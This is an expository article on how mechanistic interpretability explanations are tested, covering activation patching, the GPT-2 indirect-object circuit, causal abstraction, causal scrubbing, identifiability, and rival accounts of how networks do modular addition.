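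The corrupted sentence determines what the score measures. The Colosseum is also a landmark, so the two runs differ mainly in which landmark the sentence names. If the corrupted sentence were "My dog is in", a component could score well just by indicating that the sentence is about a landmark. According to Mechanistic Validity's *A01 — Structural Causal Models (Pearl Causal Hierarchy)*, a high score shows that a component is causally important, but doesn't rule out that a different set of components could produce the same result.

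### A circuit for choosing between two names

The best-known explanation tested in this way concerns GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how the model completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the *indirect object*. GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher score than the other name in 99.3% of 100,000 such sentences, and the average difference between the two scores was 3.56.

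The model has 144 *attention heads*, components that copy information from earlier words to later ones. Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output. They patched one head at a time along selected routes through the network, to separate its direct effect on the answer from its effect on other heads. They ended up with a *circuit* of 26 heads, which does three main things:

1. Some heads detect that "John" has occurred before and record where.
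2. Others pass this information to the end of the sentence, where it steers a later group of heads away from "John".
3. The later group, the *name movers*, copies the name that is left.

To test the circuit, they replaced the output of every head outside it with an average over sentences of the same form that contained three unrelated names. This kept the grammar but removed the information about which name was repeated. They then tested the circuit against three criteria.

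*Faithfulness* here means that the circuit does the task about as well as the whole model. The circuit's average score difference was within 0.46 of the model's 3.56, so it kept 87% of the performance. But a smaller circuit that left out several groups of heads came within 0.1, so it would rank higher if faithfulness were the only test.

A circuit is *complete* if it still matches the model after the same heads are removed from both, and *minimal* if every head in it contributes something. Both criteria allow for backups. For example, a model might have two identical routes, A and B, that each produce the right answer, so either one is enough.

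| Removed | Whole model | Circuit with A only | Circuit with A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | works | works | works |
| A | works | fails | works |
| B | works | works | works |
| A and B | fails | fails | fails |

The circuit with only A is faithful, as the first row shows, but it is incomplete because it fails in the second row, where the model still works. The circuit with both routes is complete. It is also minimal, because minimality requires only that each component matters after *some* set of others is removed. Removing either route alone does no harm, but each becomes essential once the other is gone.

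The circuit for names passed the minimality test, though some heads contributed as little as 1% of the original score difference. It did less well on completeness. Its 26 heads have about 67 million subsets, too many to check, so Wang and colleagues tested a sample. They found no serious mismatch between the circuit and the model when they chose subsets at random or used whole groups of heads. But when they searched for the worst subsets, the circuit and the model differed by as much as 3.09, or 87% of the original score difference. The circuit must therefore leave out something that the model can use.

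The explanation also predicts that if the model picks the name that occurs only once, repeating both names should cause errors. Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" between the two clauses, and the model then ranked the wrong name above the right one 23.4% of the time. When the inserted sentence repeated "John" instead, the rate was only 0.4%, so the extra sentence alone did not cause the errors. Wang and colleagues note that someone could have thought of this trick without knowing the circuit. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) later used the same task to study the prompts that GPT-2 small gets wrong.

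### Backup heads

Wang and colleagues also removed all the name movers at once, expecting the model to fail, but the score difference fell by only 5%. Eight other heads had taken over the copying, including some that had been doing something quite different. A researcher who ran only this ablation would have concluded that the name movers hardly matter, although they normally supply most of the answer.

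Wang and colleagues suspect that other heads compensate for an ablated one because of *dropout*, a training technique that switches off parts of a network at random and so favors networks that can do without any one part. They did not test this explanation. Whatever the cause, an ablation measures how well the network does without a component, which can be very different from how much the component contributes when it is there. Patching only the direct route from a head to the output comes closer to measuring that contribution, because the other heads cannot compensate.

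### What counts as an effect

The same data can look quite different under another measure. GPT-2 small almost always gives "Mary" a higher probability than "John", but the right name gets a probability of only 49% on average, because other words are also possible. An ablation that made "them" the most likely next word might leave the difference between the two names' scores unchanged.

A fractional score can also make a tiny effect look large. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, give the example of a model that assigns the right name a probability of 0.505. If patching lowers this to 0.5025, it removes about half of the model's preference between the two names but doesn't change the answer. Counting only changed answers, however, can miss a substantial effect. If three components each supply a third of a strong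 preference, patching any one of them will change no answers. Makelov and colleagues prefer the fractional score for this reason, while Wu and colleagues prefer to count answers.

### Changing the network and the hypothesis together

Ablation and patching show where something important happens. An *interchange intervention* tests a claim about what an activation stands for. The researcher writes the hypothesis as a small algorithm, makes the same swap in the network and the algorithm, and compares their outputs.

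Suppose a network adds three numbers, and the hypothesis is that one location in it stores the sum of the first two. The *base* input is (1, 2, 3), for which the network outputs 6. The researcher runs the network on a *source* input, (4, 5, 7), and copies the activation at that location into the base run. If the hypothesis is right, the location now holds 4 + 5 = 9, and the network will add the third base number to it:

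9 + 3 = 12

On a rival hypothesis, the location stores the sum of the last two numbers. It then holds 5 + 7 = 12, and the network will add the first base number:

1 + 12 = 13

Before the swap, both hypotheses predict the right answer for every input, including 6 for this one. After the swap, an output of 12 would count against the rival hypothesis, and an output of 13 would count against the original.

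Experimenters have to choose the source carefully. With (4, 5, 6), the first hypothesis predicts 9 + 3 = 12 and the rival predicts 1 + 11 = 12, so the test can't distinguish them. This happens whenever the first and third numbers change by the same amount between base and source, as they do here, where both increase by 3.

Researchers therefore use many pairs of inputs and report the share on which the network and the hypothesis agree:

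interchange accuracy = pairs with the same output after the swap / all pairs tested

If the numbers are random digits from 0 to 9, the two hypotheses make the same prediction for 6.7% of pairs. For a network that stores the sum of the last two numbers, the wrong hypothesis would therefore score 6.7% and the right one 100%. With carelessly chosen pairs, such as sources made by adding the same amount to every base number, both hypotheses would score 100%.

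*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) developed this kind of test from the theory of *causal abstraction*. To compare a network with an algorithm, a researcher can change the network and then translate the resulting activations into the algorithm's terms, or translate the change first and make it in the algorithm. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if the two results always match. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) states this condition for all pairs of base and source inputs, though in practice researchers test a sample. Geiger (2025) shows that ablation, patching, circuit analysis and several other methods can be described as special cases of causal abstraction. But if there is no limit on how complicated the translation can be, an algorithm can fit a network too easily, a problem that *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*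 (2025) discusses.

*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) gives an example of a network that always answers correctly but fails the test, because swapping its activations gives outputs that the proposed algorithm does not predict. The researcher may have looked in the wrong place, since a network can spread a quantity over many units instead of storing it in one. The paper introduced *distributed alignment search*, which trains a program to find a combination of units, called a *direction*, that gives the predicted outputs after a swap. The researcher then swaps only the part of the activation that lies along this direction.

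### The illusion of a meaningful direction

Makelov and colleagues showed that such a search can find a direction that the network doesn't normally use. Their smallest example is a network that simply outputs its input. It has three hidden units. The first and third copy the input, and the second is always 0. The output is

0 × first + 2 × second + 1 × third

The first unit is *disconnected*, because nothing after it uses its value. The second is *dormant*, because its value could affect the output but doesn't change with the input. Only the third unit carries the signal.

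Next, we patch from input 5 into input 1 along the direction that weights the first two units equally. These units sum to 5 in the source run and to 1 in the base run, so the patch adds 2 to each unit to raise the sum by 4.

| Run | First unit | Second unit | Third unit | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Input 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Input 1, patched from input 5 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

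The patch took the difference between the two inputs from the disconnected unit and carried it to the dormant unit, which had never varied before. The output is therefore 5, the same as if the direction had stored the input.

Makelov and colleagues found the same thing in GPT-2 small. They searched for a direction that records which of the two names came first, in both an *MLP layer* and the *residual stream*. The MLP layer is a block of ordinary units that Wang and colleagues had found to contribute little to this task. The residual stream is the running total to which every layer adds its output. A table of weights reduces the MLP layer's 3,072 activations to 768 numbers, so at least three quarters of the possible directions there are disconnected. Makelov and colleagues patched along each direction they found, then removed its disconnected part and patched again.

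| What they patched | Share of the preference removed | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Direction in the MLP layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole MLP layer | −8% | 0% |
| Direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| The whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

(Above 100%, the model on average prefers the wrong name. In the residual stream, "disconnected" means the part that the name movers do not read.)

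Patching one direction in the MLP layer had a large effect, while patching the entire layer slightly strengthened the right answer. That makes little sense if the layer normally supplies this information. A direction with an even stronger effect could be found after the layer's weights were replaced with random ones, so the effect did not depend on anything the layer had learned. The direction in the residual stream, by contrast, kept most of its effect without the disconnected part. It was also close to the direction that most affects which name the name movers copy, with a similarity of 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for two random directions.

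The illusion matters for methods that edit a model's knowledge. Some of these methods change the weights of one MLP layer, for example to make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Makelov and colleagues showed that these edits are nearly equivalent to patching along a direction, so an edit can work in a layer that never stored the fact.

### The reply, and what is left of the dispute

Wu and colleagues, several of whom had developed the search method, objected to the word "illusion". They thought Makelov and colleagues had discovered ordinary facts about how networks spread information over units. They argued that directions that everyone accepts also fail the test for illusions, and they used the three-unit network to show this. The third unit carries the signal, but when they removed the disconnected part of its direction, patching from input 5 into input 1 gave an output of 1.8 instead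 of 5.

That number depends on whether the vector is rescaled before patching. Removing part of a direction leaves a shorter vector, here (0, 0.4, 0.2), and Wu and colleagues patched with it without rescaling. Patching along a direction normally means first rescaling the vector to length one, as Makelov and colleagues did. The output is then 5, and the third unit passes the test, but so does the misleading direction. This network has one output, so only one direction can affect it, and removing the disconnected part always leaves that same direction. The example therefore can't show whether the test works in a layer with 768 connected directions.

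Wu and colleagues' other objections are stronger. The direction in the MLP layer changed only 4.2% of answers, which they count as a failure to find anything, since their own searches in other models often reached about 85%. In the experiments on facts, Makelov and colleagues had fitted each direction to a single pair of facts. Almost any layer may contain a direction that turns one particular answer into another, and such a direction would probably not work for other facts. Makelov and colleagues also concede that the roles in their small network depend partly on how the network is described. If someone chose different combinations of its three units as the basic ones, the misleading direction would take the role of the third unit. They say that doing this in GPT-2 would require mixing activations from different components.

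The two groups agree on most of the measurements. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search for name order in GPT-2, they changed 70% of answers by patching the residual stream and 4% by patching the MLP layer, and they concluded that the MLP layer carries hardly any of this information. The two groups still disagree about which measure to use and about whether a direction that works through a dormant route tells us something about the network. Such a direction does show that the network could respond to the change. To claim that the network normally uses the direction, a researcher must also show that the part of it that varies between inputs affects later layers.

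In the original circuit, Wang and colleagues named two heads in one layer as carriers of the name-order information. Wu and colleagues also found that these were the two most important heads in that layer, but patching a direction in either one alone changed no answers, and patching both together changed fewer than 20%. The information seems to be spread over all the layer's heads.

### Causal scrubbing

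Researchers use interchange interventions to test predictions about how an output will change. *Causal scrubbing*, a method developed by Redwood Research, makes only changes that should preserve the network's performance if the hypothesis is correct. Suppose the hypothesis is that a location stores the sum of the first two numbers. Researchers can then replace the activation from (1, 2, 3) with the one from (0, 3, 9), because 0 + 3 = 1 + 2, and the output should still be 6. If the location instead stores the sum of the last two numbers, the output will be 1 + 12 = 13.

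The full method makes all such replacements at once. In Redwood Research's example, the hypothesis is that one part of a network checks whether the first number is above 3, a second part checks the second number, and a third part reports whether either check succeeded. The remaining number is supposed to be irrelevant. For the input (5, 6, 7), the procedure starts at the output and works backwards:

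1. For each part that the hypothesis mentions, pick a random input that gives the same result at that point. The first part can take its activation from (8, 0, 4), because 8 is also above 3.
2. For everything the hypothesis calls irrelevant, use a value from any random input.
3. Do the same for whatever feeds into each part, and continue until reaching the inputs.
4. Run the network on this mixture and compare its average performance with the original.

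The more detailed a hypothesis is, the more replacements it permits and the harder the test is to pass. Redwood Research tested three claims about a small network that checks whether brackets are balanced. On a scale where 100% is the network's normal performance and 0% is its performance with shuffled labels, one pair of claims scored 88%, another pair scored 84%, and all three together scored 72%.

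The method gave a lower score to the usual account of *induction*, in which a language model that has seen "A B" earlier in a text predicts "B" after the next "A". This account involves heads in two layers, one of which looks up the previous token. In a two-layer model, it recovered only 35% of the performance. The score rose to 86% after the researchers allowed the heads to compare three tokens instead of one and added more routes. The low first score showed that the account was incomplete but did not identify what was missing.

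It is also unclear how good a score of 86% is. One of the researchers wrote a few months later that their biggest regret was thinking they knew how to interpret these numbers. A partly correct explanation may or may not be enough to predict the network's mistakes, and the score alone isn't enough to tell which. The researcher proposed judging explanations by whether people can use them, for example to construct inputs on which the network fails. The team later gave up interpretability research, partly because of results like these.

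### Which wrong explanations get through?

Jenner, Garriga-Alonso and Zverev (2023), in *A comparison of causal scrubbing, causal abstractions, and related methods*, found that each method they compared accepts some hypotheses that another rejects. The table compares causal scrubbing with interchange accuracy, the usual test for causal abstraction.

| Flaw in the hypothesis | Interchange accuracy | Causal scrubbing |
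|---|---|---|
| It says that every part matters and stores everything it receives | can reject it | accepts it |
| It includes an extra step that never affects the output | accepts it | accepts it |
| It predicts wrong outputs whose errors cancel on average | rejects it | can accept it |
| It fails only when activations from many inputs are mixed | can accept it | can reject it |

In the first case, causal scrubbing can only replace an activation with an identical one, so the output cannot change and the explanation passes the test. Neither method detects the second flaw, because both compare only outputs. Strict causal abstraction would detect it because it also compares the intermediate steps, but interchange accuracy omits that comparison.

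The third case arises because causal scrubbing compares averages. Suppose a network's loss is 0.1 on one input and 0.9 on another, and the replacements swap these losses. The average is still 0.5, although the network now behaves differently on both inputs. In *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, Scheurer, Phil3 and colleagues (2023) tested the method on artificial examples whose workings they knew. It confirmed the correct hypotheses and could measure how wrong many others were, but some incorrect ones passed. The paper attributes this mainly to changes in loss that cancel out in the average.

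Causal scrubbing has an advantage in the fourth case because it treats every route from input to output separately and can use a different input for each. An interchange intervention inserts one value at a location, and everything after that location receives the same value. Causal scrubbing's stricter test takes a lot of computation, since the number of routes can grow exponentially with the size of the hypothesis.

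Neither method can separate two features that always occur together in the data. If every photograph of a cow shows grass, any replacement that preserves "cow" also preserves "grass", so a grass detector mislabelled as a cow detector will pass causal scrubbing. As in tests of behaviour, only photographs of cows without grass can separate the two.

### Matching the claim to the experiment

Each experiment answers a narrow question, so some researchers have recently recommended stating that question before drawing a conclusion. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, sort claims into three levels taken from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Their example is a language model that refuses harmful requests.

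- *Association.* A probe can predict from a layer's activations whether the model will refuse. This shows that the information is there, but not that the layer produces the refusal.
- *Intervention.* Changing those activations changes how often the model refuses. This shows that the change works on the prompts tested. It doesn't show that the researchers have found *the* mechanism of refusal, or that the change will work on new kinds of prompt.
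- *Counterfactual.* A user has tricked the model into complying with one particular request. Which change to the activations would have made it refuse that request?

Joshi and colleagues argue that researchers often report evidence from one level in the language of a higher one. In a typical paper, researchers remove a circuit, see that behaviour changes on the chosen prompts, and call the circuit a key mediator of the behaviour. By Joshi and colleagues' standard, the experiments on GPT-2 support a claim like "these 26 heads, with the others held at their averages, reproduce 87% of the preference on sentences of this form".

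The view that counterfactual claims are largely impossible to verify without carefully controlled data seems too strict for some questions about networks. A patient can't both take and not take the same drug on the same morning, but a researcher can run a network again on the same prompt with one activation changed and see whether it refuses. The second run can't show, however, whether the change altered only what the researcher intended, such as the model's estimate of harm, or several things at once.

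Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2024), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, turn the standard into four measurements. They divide the network and the proposed algorithm into matching steps, and require explicit translations from activations to the algorithm's terms and back. Each measurement is an error rate, the share of inputs on which the network and the algorithm disagree.

| | Compare the internal states | Insert the algorithm's result and compare the final output |
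|---|---|---|
| One step at a time | component equivalence | component replaceability |
| All steps up to that point | prefix equivalence | prefix replaceability |

The second row is included because errors add up. If each of ten steps is wrong on a different 1% of inputs, every step looks nearly perfect but the whole algorithm could be wrong on 10%. The first column is for detecting invented intermediate steps, which tests of the output alone will miss.

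Palumbo and colleagues applied the measurements to a small network that decides whether a logical formula can be true. For example, "(x or y) and (y or not z)" is true if y is true. Each of their formulas had ten clauses like the two in parentheses and up to five variables, and the network was right on 99.76% of them. According to their explanation, the first half of the network reads the clauses. In the second half, 34 units test different combinations of true and false values for the variables, and the network outputs "yes" if any unit finds a combination that makes the formula true.

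There are two descriptions of what each unit does. In the simple one, a unit becomes active if the formula is true under any of a fixed set of combinations. The detailed one allows more complicated rules, including combinations that make a unit less active.

| Version | Wrong about which units are active | Wrong final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | 30.9% | 0.3% |
| Detailed | 18.2% | 1.3% |

(The figures are upper limits that allow for sampling error.)

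The simple version describes what happens inside the network much less accurately than the detailed one, but it predicts the network's answers better, so researchers who tested only outputs would have chosen it. The results for both versions also depended on the replacement value. To insert the algorithm's result into the network, the researchers set each active unit to 2, although they counted a unit as active from 0.5 upwards. Without this higher value, the inserted results changed the network's answer on up to 13.5% of formulas for the simple version and 24.9% for the detailed one.

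## Can several incompatible explanations pass the same test?

Palumbo and colleagues' two descriptions of the same units both had errors, so a researcher could compare them. When two incompatible explanations both get a perfect score, a researcher can't use the test to choose between them. A question about a network is *identifiable* if the possible evidence leaves only one answer.

The smallest example is XOR ("exclusive or"), a function that takes two inputs, a and b, and outputs 1 if exactly one of them is 1. At least two formulas compute it:

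- The *overlap formula* is (a or b) and not (a and b). It accepts every case with a 1 in it, then excludes the case with two.
- The *two-case formula* is (a and not b) or (b and not a). It checks separately for each way of having exactly one 1.

| a | b | a or b | a and b | a and not b | b and not a | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
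| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The formulas agree on all four inputs, so a network's outputs can't show which one it uses. But their intermediate steps differ. Suppose a researcher knows which unit holds the leftmost step of the formula, runs the network on (1, 1), and replaces that unit's activation with the one from (1, 0). Under the overlap formula, "a or b" is 1 for both inputs, so the output stays 0. Under the two-case formula, "a and not b" changes from 0 to 1, and so does the output. This swap would show which of the two formulas the network uses, but researchers seldom know which unit to change. They have to search the units for the steps, and they may find matches in more than one place.

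### Checking every explanation of a small network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks small enough for an exhaustive search. Their XOR network had two hidden layers of three units each. They counted two explanations as incompatible if they proposed different algorithms, or if they placed the same algorithm in different parts of the network. They searched in two ways:

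- *Circuit first.* They listed every possible circuit and ran each one with the rest of the network removed. Of these, 85 gave the right answer every time. They then looked for logic gates, such as "and" or "or", that fitted the activations of each unit. A circuit had 535.8 consistent interpretations on average, which makes 45,543 in total.
- *Algorithm first.* They listed 56 formulas for XOR and picked two to test on this network. For each one, they looked for groups of units that could hold its intermediate steps, and checked them with interchange interventions. They found 159 placements with a perfect score, including some for each formula.

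One circuit can have hundreds of interpretations because an activation can be any number, while a logic gate outputs only 0 or 1. The researcher has to decide which activations count as 1. For example, an invented network has two units, P = a + b and Q = 2 − a − b, and outputs 1 if both are at least 1.

| Inputs | P | Q | Smaller of the two | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| both 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
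| one of each | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| both 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If activations of 1 and 2 both count as "yes", P indicates whether at least one input is 1, and Q indicates whether at least one input is 0. The network outputs 1 when both conditions are true. If only an activation of 2 counts as "yes", P indicates whether both inputs are 1, and Q indicates whether both inputs are 0. The network outputs 1 when neither condition is true. Both readings give the right answer on every input, but they assign different functions to each unit.

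We can tell the two readings apart by swapping activations. If we run the network on (1, 0) but insert P's activation from (0, 0), the smaller number becomes 0 and so does the answer. The "at least one" reading predicts this, but the "both" reading predicts 1. There are 16 ways to choose the two inputs, and the "at least one" reading correctly predicts the effect of swapping P in all of them, while the "both" reading does so in only 6.

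Interventions can therefore reject explanations that fit all the ordinary activations, but many explanations still passed in the networks that Méloux and colleagues studied. Some of these differ only slightly. If a later unit copied P, swapping either one would have the same effect, so a researcher could place the step in either. Counting such cases separately makes the total larger than the number of substantially different explanations, but it doesn't explain why two different formulas both passed.

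Méloux and colleagues repeated the search with other two-input functions and network sizes. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the circuit-first search and from 8 to 3,700 in the algorithm-first search. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect placement, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. The true numbers of explanations are higher, because the search skipped circuits that kept more than 70% of the network.

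The test for circuits was lenient, though, because a circuit only had to give the right outputs on its own. Some of the 85 circuits would probably fail the completeness test that Wang and colleagues applied to GPT-2 small. The algorithm-first result is harder to dismiss because those explanations also had to predict the effects of swaps.

### Does the problem persist in larger models?

Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. They could search only its last few layers, which had three units each, and found 3,209 circuits there that reproduced the output. It was still unclear whether language models have the same problem.

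*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) gives a mathematical reason to expect several incompatible explanations to pass the same test. Suppose three components add 3, 2 and 1 to the score for the right answer. The first adds as much as the other two together, so two circuits with no component in common produce the same score. Thirty components can form more than a billion subsets. Many of these will have nearly the same total, and small differences don't matter as long as the right answer still has the highest score.

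Experiments on real models confirm that alternative explanations exist, but the results conflict on how much those explanations differ. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) kept the task fixed and varied the statistics of the inputs, using Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion weights. The resulting circuits had different components but were functionally interchangeable, which suggests that they were different samples of one mechanism. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) instead varied seven analytical choices, using only defensible options, and found circuits that were not interchangeable.

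*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected groups of neurons in three families of language models. Alternatives were common when a model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident. The argument about sums seems to predict the opposite, since small differences are less likely to change a confident model's answer. Both may be right, because that argument concerns whole circuits, while the experiment concerned small groups of neurons.

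### Any algorithm can fit if the translation is complicated enough

Because a network may spread one step over many units, researchers often translate its activations into new numbers, swap some of those, and translate back. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Denis Sutter and colleagues proved that if the translation may be arbitrarily complicated, *any* algorithm for a task can be matched perfectly to *any* network that performs it. The theorem has five assumptions:

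1. The possible inputs can be put in a list, as all texts can.
2. Different inputs always produce different activations, in every layer.
3. In every layer, each possible output has some activation that leads to it.
4. The network has enough room for the algorithm's steps, in the right order.
5. The network gives the right answers.

Under the second assumption, each activation uniquely identifies its input. The translation can therefore recover the input and compute whatever the algorithm would have computed from it, whether that is "a or b" or "a and not b". After the swap, it can return an activation that leads to the output the algorithm requires, and the third assumption guarantees that one exists. The match is perfect, but the translation performs the computation that the explanation attributes to the network. Probes can go wrong in the same way, by learning the task themselves.

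The theorem shows only that such a translation exists, so Sutter and colleagues tried to learn one with a second, reversible network. They used Pythia models, the task of choosing between two names, and an algorithm whose one intermediate step recorded the order in which the names appeared. The algorithm reached 100% interchange accuracy on models with random weights, which can't do the task. This goes beyond the theorem, which assumes a network that gives the right answers. In another experiment, a small random network for comparing pairs of objects reached over 80%.

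The usual remedy is to allow only *linear* translations, which can rotate the activations but can't act as lookup tables. This helped in the experiments. A Pythia model with 410 million weights began to learn the name task after about 3,000 training steps. The most complicated translation matched the model almost perfectly throughout, even before training. The linear translation improved roughly as the model did and came close to a perfect match only at the end.

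However, restricting the test to linear translations assumes that networks store each quantity along a direction in their activations (the *linear representation hypothesis*). A linear test will miss anything stored another way. Róbert Csordás and colleagues found that small networks trained to repeat sequences recorded a symbol's position in the size of an activation. Sutter and colleagues lean towards the linear hypothesis for the name task but say they can't justify this formally. The linear translation sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so it may have learned part of the task itself.

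In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) defend the theory behind these tests without requiring translations to be linear. They compare the theorem to an older argument by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle that, under a loose enough definition, almost any physical object carries out almost any computation. They accept that a network implements an algorithm under any translation, however complicated, because the translation gives real control over the network's output. But they deny that every such match is a good explanation, because a good one should also predict what the network will do in new cases. For example, if a child uses a general method to compare pairs of shapes and pairs of faces, she should also be able to compare arrows.

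Sutter and colleagues' results support this reply. When they learned the translation with one set of names and tested it with another, it failed, so it had apparently memorised the names. Geiger and colleagues also cite work in which linear translations helped predict how a model would handle variants of a task, such as the same question about prices in a different currency. Researchers can test any translation on new cases without assuming how the network stores information, but the result depends on which cases they think of trying.

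### Too little evidence, or too many routes

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes two reasons why several explanations can pass the same test. The first is *underspecification*, in which there is too little evidence to choose between them. This is the main problem for probes and sparse autoencoders, and the remedy is to allow fewer kinds of explanation. The second is *overdetermination*, in which the network has several routes that can each produce the output on their own. This mainly affects ablation and the search for circuits, and the remedy is to test more interventions.

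The paper proposes treating an explanation as an estimate, like a statistic calculated from a sample. Researchers would first declare three things: the set of questions that the explanation should answer, the class of explanations they allow, and a measure of error. Each candidate then gets a score:

error = average, over all the questions, of the gap between the explanation's answer and the network's

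The task is identifiable if exactly one of the allowed explanations has the lowest error. If several tie, the researcher should report all of them. If even the best one has a large error, none of the allowed explanations is good.

The paper's smallest example is a network that copies its input X into two units, A and B, and outputs 1 if either unit is 1. The allowed explanations are the four possible circuits, with every unit outside the circuit fixed at 0. Suppose X is 1 half the time and five questions count equally: what the network outputs when nobody intervenes, and what it outputs when the researcher sets A to 0, A to 1, B to 0 or B to 1.

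| Circuit | Error without intervention | Error over all five questions |
|---|---|---|
| neither unit | 50% | 70% |
| A only | 0% | 20% |
| B only | 0% | 20% |
| A and B | 0% | 0% |

The circuit with only B is wrong on two questions. When the researcher sets A to 1, the network always outputs 1, but the circuit leaves out A and still outputs X. When the researcher sets B to 0, the network still gets X through A, but the circuit outputs 0. The circuit is wrong half the time on each of these questions, so its average error is 20%.

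Three circuits perfectly explain the model's ordinary outputs. The two smallest are mirror images of each other, so there is no fair way to choose between them. Only the circuit with both units also explains the results of the interventions. Adding tests can reduce the number of perfect explanations but never increase it.

In a large network, though, nobody knows in advance which interventions will distinguish the routes. The proposal also doesn't prevent researchers from choosing the questions or the allowed class to favour the explanation they prefer. It only requires them to state those choices, so readers can judge whether a unique answer came from the evidence or from a short list of candidates.

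### Is there one true mechanism?

Realists hold that there is a single mechanism to find. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that a trained network contains one ideal explanation of its own behaviour, made up of the structures the network has learned. They define an explanation as faithful to the extent that its steps match the network's activations at each layer, so matching the outputs isn't enough.

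A realist holds that there is a fact about whether an XOR network uses the overlap formula, the two-case formula or something else. The invented network with units P and Q uses something else, because it adds the inputs, subtracts the sum from 2, and compares the two numbers. The "at least one" reading describes this computation correctly but in less detail, and the "both" reading is wrong. A network with two sufficient routes does not refute realism, since its true mechanism includes both routes.

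For realists, the harder problem is finding the mechanism when the arithmetic doesn't make it obvious. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that they need evidence singling out one explanation, which is again the requirement of identifiability. Matching an algorithm's steps to activations also requires a translation between them, so realists need a reason to rule out translations that do all the computation themselves.

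Pragmatists judge an explanation by how well it helps them predict and control a system. For someone who only wants to predict the output of XOR, the two formulas are equally good, and so is a table of the four answers with no intermediate steps. Someone who wants to force the output to 0 by changing P needs the "at least one" reading, because the "both" reading gives the wrong prediction. The choice between explanations therefore matters for some purposes but not for others. Méloux and colleagues compare the cases where it doesn't matter to classical mechanics, which has two formulations that assume different underlying quantities but predict the same results.

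Geiger and colleagues put most weight on predicting new cases, and XOR is an awkward test of that view because it has only four inputs. Once a researcher has tried all four, the only new cases left are interventions.

A third position is that qualities such as simplicity can break ties. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, call these qualities *explanatory virtues* and argue that an explanation that has them is more likely to be true. They consider three virtues the most useful for choosing between explanations:

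- *Simplicity*, which researchers can measure by the number of parts in an explanation, the length of its description, or the length of the shortest program that produces it.
- Being *hard to vary*, which means that small changes to the explanation make it worse.
- *Fruitfulness*, which means success on data that were not available when someone proposed the explanation.

None of them clearly settles the choice between the two XOR formulas. The overlap formula looks simpler because it has four operations ("or", "and", "not", "and") and the two-case formula has five. But if "not both" and "one but not the other" each count as a single operation, as they do in some lists of logic gates, both formulas have three. Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that interpretability still lacks an agreed measure of simplicity.

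Both formulas are also hard to vary. Changing any "and" to "or" or any "or" to "and", or dropping a "not", makes either formula give wrong answers. They give the same output for every possible input, so fruitfulness can't distinguish them without interventions. Méloux and colleagues found that preferring simpler circuits still left more than one explanation. They doubt that one extra unit is a good reason to reject a completely different account.

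*Unification*, the ability to explain several observations together, can do more to help us choose between explanations. Suppose the XOR network has another output, which reports whether a and b are both 1. The overlap formula already computes "a and b", so that step helps explain both outputs, whereas the two-case formula needs an extra step. Ayonrinde and Jaburi rate current circuit research poorly on unification because researchers mostly study one circuit at a time.

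Méloux and colleagues' results suggest that training a network to compute more functions at once reduces the number of explanations. In networks of a fixed size, there were fewer explanations as the number of functions rose from one to four, with no significant change after that. But a network could compute "a and b" separately for each output, so unification alone doesn't prove that it shares the step. An intervention can test this, because changing a shared step should affect both outputs.

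## How have researchers decided between rival accounts of how networks add?

Researchers found the competing formulas for XOR by deliberately looking for alternatives. For *modular addition*, several teams studied nearly the same networks and published contradictory accounts. Modular addition wraps around at a limit, like hours on a clock, where five hours after 9 o'clock is 2 o'clock. The disagreement is more surprising because the networks are small enough to run on every possible pair of numbers.

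### Adding angles

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, to add numbers that wrap around at 113. They used 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs for training. The network soon memorised those, but it got nearly all the others right only much later, after around 10,000 passes through the data. This delayed jump in accuracy is called *grokking*.

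According to their account, the network turns numbers into angles. On a clock with 12 hours, it would work like this:

1. Place each number on a circle, 30° apart. The 9 is at 270° and the 5 at 150°.
2. Add the angles. The sum is 420°, which is the same direction as 60°.
3. Score every possible answer by how close its angle is to the result. The 2 is at 60°, so it gets the highest score.

The network stores an angle as its cosine and sine, so adding two angles requires multiplication:

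cos(x + y) = cos x × cos y − sin x × sin y

For 9 and 5, this gives 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5, the cosine of 60°.

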